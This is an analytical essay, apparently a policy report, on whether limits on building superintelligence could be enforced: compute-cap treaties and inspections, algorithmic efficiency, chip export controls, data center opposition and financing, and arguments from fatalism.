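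For suspected secret sites, the treaty provides up to 20 inspections a year in each country, with access within 24 hours. But the council that approves them would at first consist of the United States and China, and it decides by consensus, so either country could block an inspection of its own territory. A refusal would alarm the other country, which could still use satellites, spies and whistleblowers but could not inspect the site.

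Companies and researchers would first face penalties under domestic law, and countries would first face sanctions. If those failed, members could disrupt the project, and *The Closing Window* accepts that this might take military force in extreme cases. Aguirre relies more on liability, including personal and sometimes criminal liability for executives. He would also build controls into the chips, so that a large cluster would stop computing unless it regularly received permission from a remote "governor".

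Aguirre writes that the relevant chips already have the hardware for a first version of this system. MIRI is less confident. It expects that owners could bypass the security of current chips, and cites an estimate that secure controls would take two to five years to develop. Aguirre may be right about companies that mostly want to obey the law, but controls used to enforce a treaty between rivals have to withstand attacks by governments. In August 2026 *The Closing Window* still called for this technology to advance beyond prototypes and demonstrations, so an early treaty would have to depend on in-person inspections of buildings.

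American and Russian inspectors made hundreds of site visits in the first few years after the START treaty on nuclear weapons took effect in 1994, and the IAEA monitors more than 700 nuclear facilities. These precedents show that rivals can agree to intrusive inspections. They are weaker evidence that inspections would work for AI, because inspectors can recognize a missile by sight but can't tell by looking at a chip whether it is answering a customer's question or training a prohibited model.

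### Better algorithms

A fixed cap on compute does not hold models to a fixed level of ability, because researchers keep finding ways to reach the same level with fewer operations. If efficiency triples each year, then after five years a training run at the cap will achieve what would have taken 243 (3⁵) times as much compute at the start. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) describes the same trend from an inspector's point of view. At about that rate, a model that needed 10,000 H100s to train in 2022 would have needed about 1,000 in 2024.

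Tripling is an estimate from 2024, and newer ones are mostly higher. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) compares models across many tests and finds that the compute needed for a given capability falls about sixfold a year. Its results for three families of models range from no improvement to a factor of 50. MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* is at the high end. Ho reviewed these and other estimates in February 2026 and settled on about tenfold a year, with an 80% chance that the true figure is between 2 and 50. He warns that the evidence is poor, because companies seldom publish how much compute they use and models can do better on tests than in real work.

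| Efficiency gain per year | Source of the figure | Gain after five years at a fixed cap |
|---|---|---|
| 2 times | Low end of Ho's range | 32 times |
| 3 times | The 2024 estimate | 243 times |
| 6 times | *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* | 7,776 times |
| 10 times | Ho's best guess | 100,000 times |
| 50 times | High end of Ho's range | about 310 million times |

Even so, a cap would slow progress considerably. *From AGI to ASI* (2026) divides current progress into three factors: computing per dollar grows by a factor of 1.5 a year, spending on hardware by 2.5, and the efficiency of algorithms by 3, for a combined factor of about 11. A cap would stop companies from using the first two to run larger training runs, leaving only the factor of 3 from algorithms. Cheaper hardware would still make it easier for anyone evading the cap to assemble a secret cluster.

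### How much of the gain depends on scale

These rates come from a period when companies were also making their training runs much larger. Some of the measured gain may depend on that growth, in which case efficiency would improve more slowly under a cap.

Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, investigated an estimate that algorithms became 22,000 times as efficient between 2012 and 2023. They removed individual improvements from a small language model and measured how much more compute it then needed to perform as well as before. The improvements they tested accounted for less than a factor of 10. From other published research, they estimated that those they had not tested added less than another factor of 10.

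Gundlach and colleagues attribute most of the missing gain to two changes that help large models much more than small ones. These were the switch to the transformer from an older type of network, the LSTM, and a better rule for dividing compute between a larger model and more training data. In their experiments, as reported by Ho, the transformer was 6.3 times as efficient as the LSTM at 10¹⁵ FLOP and 26 times as efficient at 3 × 10¹⁶. When they extrapolated this pattern to the large models of 2023, they could account for a total gain of 3,360 times. The two changes made up 88% of that gain, measured on a logarithmic scale.

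If this is right, companies made much of their progress by using a few good ideas on ever larger machines, and a cap would stop them from continuing. At small scale, Gundlach and colleagues found gains of less than 100-fold over 11 years, or at most about 1.5-fold a year. At that rate, five years under a fixed cap would bring about an 8-fold gain instead of a 243-fold one.

But their largest experiments used about 10¹⁸ FLOP, and the conclusion about 2023 models extrapolates from them by five orders of magnitude. They also did not measure gains from the training that companies now give models after the initial training. Ho thinks better data explains a large share of recent progress, and notes that models improved in the year before he wrote even though training compute hardly grew. He also compares OpenAI's GPT-3, from 2020, with its gpt-oss-20b, from 2025, which took the same amount of compute.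 The newer model does far better on a broad exam, which suggests a gain of 2 to 5 times a year. This is close to a direct test of a fixed cap, though it covers only one pair of models and one exam.

However, some of the gain from better data would not help anyone get past today's frontier. Developers often train a small model on the output of a larger one, a method called distillation. This can make it much cheaper to match an existing model, but by itself it doesn't produce abilities the larger model lacks. The fastest estimates measure how cheaply followers catch up, so they probably exaggerate how quickly capped models would reach superintelligence.

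A cap could also slow the search for better algorithms, since some ideas that work in small experiments fail in large ones. But *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models* (2025) examined how many past innovations researchers could have developed under various caps and concluded that caps alone were unlikely to slow algorithmic progress dramatically.

### Lowering the cap and restricting research

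Governments could lower the cap as methods improve, and both proposals allow for this, but they would have to do it quickly. If efficiency tripled each year, MIRI's cap would have to fall from 10²⁴ to about 4 × 10²¹ FLOP within five years to keep the best permitted models equally capable. Sixteen H100s could do that much training in three days, so the limit on unregistered clusters would have to fall too. To preserve the original two-year margin, governments would have to cut that limit from 16 H100s to one within about two and a half years, or within 14 months if efficiency rose tenfold each year.

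Eventually ordinary computers would be powerful enough to build superintelligence. The treaty's drafters doubt that anyone could monitor those computers and think it would be wrong to try, so the draft treaty also restricts research, including work on cheaper training methods and better AI chips. According to *The Closing Window*, governments would probably need some such restrictions to hold back AI for more than a few months.

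Officials would interview researchers, track where they work, and place auditors in organizations that used to do AI research. A monitored training run could use only methods on an approved list, so an unfamiliar method would be a sign that someone had broken the rules. The US Atomic Energy Act of 1946 set a precedent by making information about atomic weapons secret from the moment anyone produced it.

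This is the weakest part of the plan. A large training run needs a large building, but a better algorithm may need only a few people and ordinary computers. The paper presenting the draft treaty concedes this about unconventional approaches to AI. A single idea can also greatly reduce the compute needed. By an estimate the paper cites, the transformer alone reduced it by a factor of 7.2, about two years of progress at the 2024 rate.

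A ban on AI research would probably slow the discovery of better algorithms a lot, though not end it, even if some researchers evaded it. AI research moves quickly because thousands of people do it full time, on expensive machines, and learn from one another. Most of them would obey the law, and those who didn't would lose their salaries, their colleagues and their access to large experiments.

### Smuggled chips, scattered sites and automated researchers

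Smuggled chips are hard to trace because no official record shows where they went. Governments could also hide chips. *The Closing Window* warns that countries expecting a ban might stockpile them, and that armed forces may refuse to let foreign inspectors into their data centers. Smuggling is a bigger threat to a treaty if a government helps, because a private group would have to assemble and power thousands of chips without its own government noticing.

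A cheat could also spread a training run over many small sites. AI companies and smaller groups are publishing research on how to do this efficiently. Inspectors could respond by lowering the size limit for unregistered clusters, limiting their memory, or looking for unusual traffic between them. Each response puts more people under supervision and would probably miss some cheats.

Developers can also make a model more capable without a large training run. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) notes that a model can do better by using more compute on each question, and that further training for a particular purpose usually takes less than 1% of the compute used in the original training. Aguirre's limit on running models and MIRI's lower threshold for existing ones are meant to address this, but they extend the rules to many more users.

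AI systems that can do AI research are a more serious threat than any of these. Restricting a few thousand people achieves little if anyone with the right model can run thousands of artificial researchers. Inspectors would then also have to control how people use models, which is hard because a model that took tens of thousands of chips to train can run on a few. Deleting the model would not solve the problem, because the weights of even the largest open models fit on an ordinary hard drive, at about a terabyte, and nobody knows how to prove to a rival that every copy is gone.

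Even then, progress might not become unstoppable at once. In a July 2026 report summarized in Epoch AI's *AI software progress*, Phil Trammell argues that millions of automated researchers could be held back by difficulty dividing up their work and combining the results. If progress depends on scale as much as Gundlach and colleagues believe, a shortage of compute would hold them back too. These are reasons to expect a delay, but a treaty should not depend on them.

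### American controls on chips for China

American policy toward China is the closest thing to a real test. In October 2022 the United States began restricting exports to China of advanced AI chips and the equipment to make them.

Despite these controls, the best Chinese open-weight model was only about three months behind the frontier in early December 2026. The controls have not stopped the flow of chips either. *The Closing Window* lists smuggling and legal sales among the ways AI chips are spreading around the world, although most are still in American data centers.

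It is harder to say what the controls have achieved. They have presumably made the best chips scarcer and more expensive in China. But nobody knows what Chinese companies would have built with as many chips as they wanted, so the three-month gap does not measure the controls' effect. Without them, there might be no gap, or China might be ahead.

Better algorithms help explain how a country with fewer chips can keep up. Ho notes that the Chinese company DeepSeek came close to OpenAI's o1 model within months while using less training compute. He thinks this is less surprising if efficiency improves severalfold a year, especially if DeepSeek also learned from the output of other models. But under a worldwide cap, nobody could legally train a stronger model for others to learn from.

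Another difference is that a treaty, unlike the controls, would require China's government to cooperate by registering its chips and admitting inspectors. At present that government has strong reasons to evade American restrictions and to pay for its own chip industry. The record since 2022 is therefore good evidence that the United States cannot stop a determined rival by refusing to sell it chips, but it is weak evidence about whether a limit that both countries wanted to keep would hold.

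### How long a limit could last, and what it would cost

Nobody knows how much compute superintelligence would take. Suppose, for illustration, that it would take 10²⁹ FLOP with the methods of 2026. A run at Aguirre's cap would then fall short by a factor of 100, and a run at MIRI's by a factor of 100,000. The table shows how long better algorithms would take to close each gap if governments never changed the caps.

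| Efficiency gain per year | Cap of 10²⁷ FLOP | Cap of 10²⁴ FLOP |
|---|---|---|
| 1.5 times | 11 years | 28 years |
| 3 times | 4 years | 10 years |
| 6 times | 2.6 years | 6 years |
| 10 times | 2 years | 5 years |

On these assumptions, a high cap with no limits on research would last only a few years. A low cap might last a few decades if governments also slowed research enough to cut the yearly gain to a factor of 1.5. If superintelligence took a tenth of the assumed compute, each period would be one year shorter at the fastest rate of gain and nearly six years shorter at the slowest.

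Every figure in the table depends on nobody training a large model in secret and on all countries with enough chips taking part. If the United States stopped alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in about six months, according to the paper that proposes the draft treaty. If only the United States and China stopped, somebody else would probably reach today's frontier in a couple of years. The figures also depend on the limit beginning before anyone has a model that can do AI research without people. METR's findings about Anthropic suggest that governments may not have long to impose the limit in time.

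The premise that limits cannot be enforced is therefore too strong for December 2026. Large training runs still depend on equipment that a few companies make and governments can find, so two determined governments could probably prevent them for some years. But nobody has tried enforcing such limits, and the most detailed plans for doing so come from people who support them. The premise could become true if chips spread, algorithms improve and AI takes over the research.

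A lasting limit would require a good deal of surveillance. Aguirre's version would mainly affect a few large companies and could work with reports from the chips, without giving officials access to data or models. MIRI's would put foreign inspectors in data centers and have officials question scientists about their work. MIRI admits that a government could abuse these powers, but argues that superintelligence would concentrate far more power in far fewer hands. This is a good answer only if superintelligence is likely to arrive without a limit. If it is impossible or a century away, people will have accepted the surveillance for little benefit.

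People would keep today's models, and Aguirre quotes the economist Michael Webb, who thought that even models of GPT-4's generation could support 20 or 30 years of remarkable economic growth. But companies could improve their general models only slightly, and some medical discoveries would come later, which Aguirre considers a real drawback. MIRI's ban on research into better chips would also affect people who have nothing to do with AI, because factories use some of the same processes to make AI chips and phone chips.

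## Whether the data center buildout is unavoidable

A treaty could halt the buildout to prevent superintelligence. But a bank, a power company or a town council can also stop a data center for reasons unrelated to superintelligence. The strong thesis's claim about the buildout therefore needs a separate test. The table gives one plausible route to each combination of outcomes.

| | Superintelligence arrives | Superintelligence does not arrive |
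|---|---|---|
| The buildout continues | Companies finish their data centers and train models there that take over AI research and keep improving. | Customers fill the data centers with ordinary work, because better models prove too hard to build or a treaty prohibits training them. |
| The buildout stops | Lenders withdraw, but researchers find methods efficient enough for the chips that companies already own. | Lenders withdraw, and researchers run short of compute before they find such methods. |

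The lower left cell shows that opponents of superintelligence cannot rely on blocking data centers to prevent it, because companies would keep the chips they have and better algorithms would get more out of them. Less compute would still make superintelligence less likely by any given date.

### Built, contracted and announced

Amazon plans about $220 billion of capital spending in 2026, Alphabet up to $205 billion, Microsoft about $170 billion and Meta up to $145 billion, according to *Fears over $828 billion AI capex spending spree* (Fortune, October 2026). These plans total up to $740 billion. The four companies spent about $410 billion in 2025, according to Tom's Hardware.

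By late October these four companies and Oracle had committed more than $3 trillion in future spending, according to a Bloomberg count reported in *Big Tech has now committed more than $3 trillion to the AI build-out* (The Next Web, October 2026). The total includes equipment, energy, leases of up to 30 years and some unrelated items. Anthropic disclosed about $895 billion in commitments of its own, mostly for computing and infrastructure, according to *Anthropic's growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter* (Fortune, November 2026). The two sums overlap because Anthropic rents computing from some of the same companies.

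These figures do not describe finished buildings. Data centers used about 485 terawatt-hours of electricity in 2025, according to *AI and data centre electricity use continue to surge, IEA finds* (Enlit World, April 2026). That is an average of about 55 gigawatts (GW), and one GW is roughly the capacity of a very large power station. A contract is weaker evidence than a building because a company can renegotiate it or go bankrupt, and an announcement may be only a press release.

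Companies have announced far more data center capacity than they have built. *Stop Saying Half of 2026 US Datacenter Capacity Is Canceled* (Knuhtsen, Barkin and Eliahou Ontiveros, 2026), an article by the research firm SemiAnalysis, reports that in April 2026 the Texas grid operator was considering requests for more than 410 GW of new connections, mostly for data centers, in a state whose record demand is about 85 GW. The firm puts such requests across the United States at more than 1,000 GW, about 18 times the average power use of all the world's data centers in 2025.

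The International Energy Agency (IEA) projected in November 2026 that data centers will use 1,000 terawatt-hours a year by 2030, about twice as much as in 2025. The projection assumes that governments carry out their current stated policies. The agency also found that planned projects in Texas, Northern Virginia, Denmark and Finland far exceed what local grids can now support, and that companies will not build all of them, according to *IEA Sees $4 Trillion In Data Center-Related Investment By 2030* (Asianet Newsable, November 2026).

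Analysts disagree about how far behind schedule the buildout is. In February the data firm Sightline Climate reported that up to 11 GW of the capacity due in 2026 had been announced but showed no sign of construction, according to Axios' *Global AI data center boom hits delays* (2026). Other outlets later used Sightline's figures to claim that half of the year's American capacity would be late or canceled. Knuhtsen and colleagues reply that satellite images show more than 5 GW under construction by the two largest builders alone, while Sightline found only about 5 GW nationwide. Their own forecast of the capacity the biggest cloud companies would build for themselves in North America in 2026 had changed by about 1% in six months.

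SemiAnalysis sells that forecast, so it has a reason to defend it, but its explanation of the difference is convincing. Most projects that fail had no equipment on order, no grid connection and often no financing, so nobody should have expected them in 2026.

Whether the buildout is unavoidable depends on the date. Data centers that are already nearly finished will open in 2027 under almost any policy. Much of the capacity that the IEA expects by 2030 does not exist yet, and since a project can take more than four years from land purchase to completion, people will soon decide whether to build a lot of it.

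### Why companies keep building

Companies are building data centers partly because they have customers. *Data Center Construction Drops Amid Record-Low Vacancies* (Innis, 2026) reports that the share of empty space in North American data centers fell to a record low while delays caused the first decline in construction since 2020. Fortune reported that Anthropic's revenue rose from $1.4 billion in the third quarter of 2025 to $17 billion a year later.

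Companies also fear that if they stop buying compute, they may lose customers to competitors that continue. Rivalry between countries gives governments a reason to help. Investors have been willing to lend, and the largest cloud companies were on track to issue more than $300 billion of bonds in 2026, according to *Bank of England sees growing financial risks as AI borrowing surges* (Reuters, November 2026).

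The public pays for part of the buildout. According to the energy analyst Lovins (2025) in *Artificial Intelligence Meets Natural Stupidity*, 36 states subsidize data centers. Colorado's biggest utility offers them a discount of 3 cents per kilowatt-hour, and other customers make up the lost revenue. *Data Centers Were on the Ballot Across the US, and They Lost* (Ruddock 2026) cites an estimate by the group Good Jobs First that a sales tax exemption in Texas will cost $3.3 billion.

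Lovins thinks companies would build the data centers without the subsidies and are simply hoping to collect extra money. If he is right, ending the subsidies would save taxpayers money and perhaps change where companies build, but it would have little effect on how much they build, which depends more on demand and credit.

### Who can stop a data center

A developer usually needs permission to use the land, a connection to the grid and a price for electricity, and a different authority handles each. Of these authorities, local governments have stopped the most projects so far. In Wake County, North Carolina, Natelli Investments withdrew its plan for a 250-megawatt (MW) data center in early 2026. The company cited changes to zoning rules, but residents had also protested and petitioned against the plan, according to Rogelberg (2026).

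Local opposition does not always stop a data center. Fortune (2026) reported that residents of Saline, Michigan, voted against a $16 billion data center and that construction began a few weeks later. Other projects go ahead with local consent. In April 2026 a Texas county approved the developer Cloudburst's project in San Marcos, worth more than $10 billion.

Several organizations count such conflicts, using different criteria. The news site Heatmap counts only projects that developers canceled because of local opposition, according to Uptime Institute's *Data center cancellations on the rise as public opposition grows* (2026). Data Center Watch also includes delays. Its figures appear in the same Fortune article, in Stan (2026), in *Grassroots groups blocked 75 data center projects worth $130 billion*, and in TechSpot's *AI data center boom hits growing resistance* (2026). McLaren (2026)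 reports in *Data center cancellations double* that the climate company Relae counts projects that stopped because of community opposition.

| Period | Projects | Planned investment | Who counted |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 | 6 canceled | not given | Heatmap |
| 2025 | 25 canceled | not given | Heatmap |
| 2025 | 48 blocked or stalled | $156 billion | Data Center Watch |
| January to March 2026 | 75 blocked or delayed | $130 billion | Data Center Watch |
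| April to June 2026 | 45 blocked or delayed | $68 billion | Data Center Watch |
| July to September 2026 | 16 stopped | $64 billion | Relae |

Relae leaves out delays, so the last row does not mean that opposition faded over the summer. It counted 16 stopped projects in that quarter of 2026, up from seven in the same quarter of 2025. Local governments formally rejected seven of the 16 and ended four with zoning bans, and developers withdrew the other five.

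The dollar figures exaggerate the effect on the buildout. Developers would have spent the money over several years, and some would never have raised it. The 25 projects canceled in 2025 had at least 4.7 GW of planned capacity, according to CRE Daily's *Data Center Cancellations Spike on Local Pushback*. That is little more than 1% of the capacity requested in Texas.

Opposition can damage a well-funded project more than a speculative one, even if the project survives. Oracle and the developer STACK planned a campus in New Mexico with its own gas-fired power supply. State officials received about 7,155 comments on the plan and postponed their decision. Oracle then replaced the planned gas turbines with fuel cells, which pollute less but still need gas. The state had already refused to let the gas pipeline cross its land, and in May 2026 federal regulators opened a full review of the pipeline.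 Oracle told investors in June that it would deliver the campus in the first half of 2027, but Knuhtsen and colleagues do not expect it to have power before 2029.

### From zoning boards to states

A statewide rule is harder to avoid than a county's. On July 14, 2026, Governor Kathy Hochul made New York the first state with a moratorium on new data centers, covering those that need more than 50 MW, according to Data Center Watch's *New York's Moratorium Marks a New Phase in Data Center Politics* (2026). ABC News' *New York to impose the country's first statewide moratorium on data centers* (2026) reported that the moratorium lasts up to a year while officials study data centers' effects on the grid and the environment.

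Maine nearly became the first state to pause large data centers. Its legislature approved an 18-month pause on those above 20 MW, but Governor Janet Mills vetoed it after lawmakers refused to exempt one redevelopment project. Maine did end its tax incentives for data centers. By July, legislators in 14 states had introduced bills to restrict new data centers.

In June, a month before New York's moratorium, Knuhtsen and colleagues dismissed such measures because they mostly covered places where little construction was planned. Maine, for example, had less than 5 MW of planned capacity. Their criticism was fair then, but in New York, projects that would use more than 12 GW, including data centers, are waiting for grid connections.

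On November 3, voters then decided on 41 local measures and supported restrictions or bans in all but one, according to *Map shows how data center measures fared across 10 states* (Trapnell, 2026). (Ruddock counts 13 states, not 10.) The exception was Harwood, North Dakota, where voters rejected an extra review for industrial projects. Ohio, which already has more than 200 data centers, had 21 of the measures. Granville, Urbana and Piqua banned new data centers outright, while Sunbury and Defiance banned those that use more than 25 MW. One Wisconsin community will require a public vote on any development costing more than $450 million.

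A measure is most likely to reach the ballot where people are already angry, so these towns were not a random sample. But a Bowling Green State University poll found that 71% of Ohioans favored a temporary ban on new construction, so the opposition extends beyond the towns that voted.

In the same election, Democrats won control of Georgia's utility commission, which sets electricity prices, for the first time since 1996. Data centers' effect on electricity bills was a central issue in the campaigns. The governors-elect of Georgia and Maine, Keisha Lance Bottoms and Hannah Pingree, have both called for a pause in data center construction, but neither had taken office by early December.

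Rules on grid connections can remove weak projects without a ban. Texas Senate Bill 6 requires developers to prove that they control a site, pay at least $100,000 for a study and agree to use less power when the grid is short of it. Knuhtsen and colleagues report that speculative applications began to slow after the law introduced these conditions. Such rules aren't meant to reduce how much companies eventually build, and they may help serious developers by shortening the queue.

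### Whether a blocked project simply moves

Bauschard expects a rejected project to move to the next county or, if necessary, to another state, federal land, the Gulf, Asia or eventually orbit.

There is some evidence that companies can find other sites when data center projects are canceled. SemiAnalysis's forecast barely changed during months of cancellations, which suggests that the largest companies found enough capacity elsewhere. Lovins notes that technology companies are good at getting communities to compete with each other in offering tax breaks, which they could not do if they had only one possible site. The federal government has also identified 16 of its own sites for data centers, according to the AI Now Institute, a research group that opposes the dominance of the large AI companies.

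But we cannot tell from a count of canceled projects how many developers built elsewhere. Moving also takes time, because a developer that leaves one county has to find land and power in another, and the places with the best connections already have long queues. Going abroad does not always help, since the IEA's list of overloaded grids includes Denmark and Finland as well as Texas. The New Mexico campus stayed where it was and fell behind schedule.

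Developers can also keep moving only while enough places accept data centers. They can build elsewhere if one county in ten refuses, but if most of the suitable counties refuse, or a state refuses for all of them, the remaining sites fill up. Some leading House Democrats called for a national moratorium in November, according to a report relayed by McLaren's publication, Planetizen. Such a law could also cover federal land, though President Trump would probably veto it. Companies could still build abroad, and only an international agreement could prevent that.

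Bauschard's second argument is that blocking data centers would be unfair. If communities block them, compute becomes scarce and its price rises. The Pentagon, the big cloud companies and the largest banks can pay more, but schools, small businesses and regional hospitals cannot. Superintelligence would then arrive anyway, "wearing a uniform or a corporate logo". He compares a moratorium to a hypothetical limit on power plants in 1925, which he thinks would have kept electricity for the rich and out of the countryside.

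Suppose, with invented numbers, that the world has 100 units of compute, that the military and the largest firms buy 60 at any price, and that everyone else uses 40. If restrictions cut the total by a fifth, to 80, the big buyers still take 60 and everyone else gets 20, half of what they had before. On these assumptions, Bauschard is right about who would suffer first.

The argument is weak because it assumes the big buyers want only 60 units, which they can still get when compute is scarce. Companies trying to build superintelligence want more compute every year. If they want 180 units next year and the world has 80, they cannot get enough even by outbidding every school and hospital. A severe enough shortage could therefore delay superintelligence as well as raise prices.

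Bauschard's two arguments are also hard to combine. If every blocked project moves elsewhere, the total supply of compute doesn't fall and nobody has to ration it. Blocking projects can cause rationing only if it reduces the buildout. Some blocked projects probably move and others disappear, but then the size of the buildout depends on how many communities refuse.

People would also keep the AI they already have. A school could keep running an open-weight model like gpt-oss-120b through a shortage. It would have less access to the newest models, which is a real loss if those models are as useful as Bauschard expects. Governments could reduce that loss by reserving compute for schools and public research, much as rural electrification brought power to places that private companies had neglected.

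Bauschard advises communities to stop fighting data centers and instead demand school funding, cheap electricity and binding environmental rules in exchange for permission. This is sensible advice for a town that wants the tax revenue. But a developer will agree to these terms only if a refusal would hurt it, so the advice works best for projects that are hard to move, whereas Bauschard claims that projects move easily.

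### Debt and patience

Lenders and shareholders could shrink the buildout faster than any town could. According to The Next Web, Alphabet and Meta now have negative free cash flow, meaning they spend more cash than their businesses bring in. They depend on savings, lenders or shareholders to cover the difference.

In late November the Bank of England warned that borrowing for AI was adding to the risks in the global financial system. It called AI financing "increasingly complex, circular and opaque", qualities that make trouble in one part of the system more likely to spread. Financing is circular when, for example, a chip maker invests in an AI company that then spends the money on the chip maker's products. The bank also said share prices depended on AI delivering the profits investors expect.

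Anthropic's ability to meet its $895 billion in commitments depends heavily on revenue growth. At its third-quarter rate of $68 billion a year, the company would need about 13 years to take in that much. If revenue kept growing by 47% a quarter, as it did in the third quarter, the company would get there within two years, but growth had already slowed from about 144% the quarter before. OpenAI's annualized revenue was about $50 billion at the end of November and had hardly changed in two months, according to *OpenAI's revenue growth rate is reportedly stagnating* (Fortune, December 2026), though OpenAI describes itself as "rapidly growing".

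This evidence shows that the buildout depends on investors' expectations, which can change within weeks, but it doesn't prove that a crash is coming. A crash would also differ from a decision to refuse data centers, since the investors who caused it might not have wanted the buildout to stop.

### How the buildout makes itself harder to stop

The strongest argument that the buildout will become unavoidable is lock-in. The AI Now Institute argues that companies could have developed AI in other ways but chose to pursue ever larger models, and that the infrastructure for those models now creates pressure to continue. Seven technology companies make up more than 30% of the value of the S&P 500, an index of large American companies, so a collapse in AI spending would hurt millions of people who own shares through their pensions. This gives governments a reason to protect the companies from failure.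 The institute thinks AI firms are trying to become too big to fail.

Sunk costs also create lock-in. Suppose a data center costs $10 billion to build and $1 billion a year to run, and earns $2 billion a year for six years. It would cost $16 billion and earn $12 billion, so nobody who knew this in advance would build it. But once it is built, closing it would not recover the $10 billion, and it earns $1 billion a year more than it costs to run. The owner therefore keeps it open, and so do the lenders if they take it over.

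Towns can also come to depend on data centers. Bauschard recommends data centers as a tax base because nobody can move one when the tax rate rises. A town that pays its teachers from that revenue will find it hard to vote for anything that might close the data center.

Kayser-Bril (2026), in *Maybe there is no AI bubble*, expects lock-in to survive even a crash. He suspects that governments would rescue the data centers to use AI for surveillance. He also compares AI with the car, which many people in central Europe saw as a dangerous toy of the rich until the 1930s. Then governments and industry built highways, offered tax incentives and dismantled the alternatives, until living without a car became almost impossible. The comparison describes well how a choice can become a necessity, but his prediction of a rescue is speculation about governments' motives.

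Lock-in does more to keep existing data centers open than to get new ones built. In the example, the owner has good reason to keep the first data center open and equally good reason not to build a second. AI equipment also ages quickly. Lovins reports that the head of Nvidia has suggested retiring chips less than two years old and using their electricity for newer ones. A railway can run for decades on its original track, but a company that wants to stay at the frontier of AI has to keep buying new chips, and lenders can refuse to fund any of those purchases.

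The debts could still push companies to expand, because many companies can repay them only if AI revenue keeps growing. The more they borrow, the greater the losses if the buildout stops, and the harder it becomes for a government to stop it. So a government that wants a smaller buildout would find it easier to act before companies have spent the $3 trillion.

### The electricity forecast of 1999

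In 1999 the American coal industry also treated growth in computing as a fact everyone else had to adjust to. It claimed that information technology would need half of the nation's electricity by 2020, and that a strong economy therefore required many more coal-fired power stations. Lovins recalls that even senior officials believed such claims. Companies built hundreds of power plants that nobody needed, and investors lost money. In 2025 data centers used only 4 to 5% of American electricity. The forecast also covered other computing equipment, but it was still far too high.

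The forecast failed partly because computers became much more efficient. Lovins expects the same to happen with AI and warns of hundreds of billions of dollars in unnecessary construction. However, efficiency may not reduce demand this time, since people use more of a service when it becomes cheaper. Lovins estimated that the world's data centers used about 41 GW on average in 2023, and the IEA's figure for 2025 is about 55 GW. If the two estimates are comparable, power use grew by roughly a third in two years. Today's data centers are also nearly full, whereas the coal industry was selling power plants for demand that had not appeared.

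The present boom therefore has better evidence behind it than the 1999 forecast did, but that evidence does not extend very far ahead. Lovins cites independent estimates of data centers' electricity use in 2030, the highest of which is seven times the lowest. A utility that builds for the highest estimate may leave households paying for idle power plants.

His remedy is to make developers guarantee that they will pay for the power they request, with bonds or insurance in case they fail. Developers who consider the buildout inevitable should have little objection to this. Insurers would charge more for projects that looked likely to collapse, so the price would be a rough measure of how certain the demand is.

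## Belief in inevitability and the responsibility of those who build

The coal industry's 1999 forecast was wrong, but people acted on it and built power plants that nobody needed. People may also act on the belief that nobody can stop AI, whether or not it is true. Voters may give up on regulation, investors may put more money into AI, and engineers may feel they are not to blame for what they build.

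### The idle argument

Cicero's *De Fato* describes an argument against making any effort. Suppose you are ill. If you are fated to recover, you will recover whether or not you call a doctor. If you are fated not to recover, a doctor can't help. Either way, there is no point in calling one. Philosophers called this the idle argument, because anyone who accepted it would never do anything.

The Stoic philosopher Chrysippus believed in fate but rejected the argument that it makes action pointless. He accepted that some events might happen whatever people do, such as the death of Socrates on a certain day. But if Laius is fated to father Oedipus, it doesn't follow that he will do so whether or not he sleeps with a woman. Similarly, if Milo is fated to wrestle at the Olympic games, he still needs an opponent. In such cases fate includes the means as well as the result, so a patient's fated recovery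 may include the visit to the doctor.

Philosophy, et cetera's *'Idle Argument' Essay* (2005) describes the faulty step as the claim that if an event will occur, it will occur whether or not you take a particular action. Applied to AI, the claim becomes "if superintelligence is coming, it is coming whether or not anyone tries to stop it." That could be false even if superintelligence arrives in 2032, since it might arrive only because nobody tried to stop it. If it never arrives, that may be because people prevented it.

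The idle argument would also give AI companies a reason to close, since they would not need to train another model if superintelligence were coming anyway. No company reasons this way, because its managers know that the result depends partly on their work.

In *Fatalism*, Craig (1998) describes one form of fatalism as the view that human choices do not influence future events, and finds it barely coherent. Most people who call AI inevitable don't hold this view. Barnett and colleagues appeal to economic incentives, which can produce a technology only by influencing what people choose. They predict that enough people will choose to build the technology, so it is reasonable to ask what might lead those people to choose differently.

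The argument "stopping is impossible, so do not try" is better than the ancient one if the speaker has shown that stopping is impossible. But usually the evidence shows only that stopping is unlikely, and an unlikely success can be worth attempting. Suppose a campaign for a treaty costs $1 billion and raises the chance of preventing a catastrophe by one percentage point. The campaign is worth the money if preventing the catastrophe is worth more than $100 billion. Amodei's call to try for a global pause despite the poor odds follows the same reasoning.

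### How the belief can make itself true

In 1948 Robert Merton, the sociologist who also studied multiple discovery, used the term "self-fulfilling prophecy" for a false belief that leads people to act in a way that makes it true. In one of his examples, a rumor that a financially sound bank is about to fail leads depositors to withdraw their money, and the withdrawals make it fail.

The political theorist Langdon Winner applied the idea to technology in *Prophets of Inevitability* (MIT Technology Review, 1998). If everyone thinks technological trends are inescapable, Winner wrote, "they probably will become so." He cited a Forbes article about electronic tracking, whose author feared that the new systems might enslave everyone to the state but concluded, "Let the chips fall where they may." Winner worried that people who ought to help decide how schools, clinics and workplaces use technology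 would see no reason to take part.

Winner overstates his case when he adds that nothing in technological change is historically necessary. The record of multiple discovery suggests that some inventions would have come soon no matter who worked on them. But his point about belief doesn't depend on that claim.

O'Sullivan describes three ways the belief could help bring about superintelligence. Investors provide money because they think it is near, researchers join the companies that seem to be building the future, and governments put off regulation to avoid holding back domestic companies. Other approaches to AI then lack money and staff, which makes the predicted one look like the only one available.

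Believing that superintelligence is inevitable can also undermine trust between governments. In the two-country game with a 10% risk of catastrophe, a country does better to hold back only if it sees at least a 28% chance that its rival will too. If both governments put that chance at 40%, both hold back. But if their advisers then persuade them that nobody can resist building superintelligence, and both lower their estimate to 10%, both build, even though the risk and the prize are the same as before.

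Believing that superintelligence is inevitable can't produce it if no method for building it works, just as a rumor can't ruin a bank that keeps all its deposits in cash. The belief may also make superintelligence less likely, since a person who becomes convinced that it is close may start campaigning for a ban. If superintelligence arrived only because people thought they couldn't stop it, the strong thesis would have been false, because they could have prevented it by believing something else.

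### What senators heard and executives wrote

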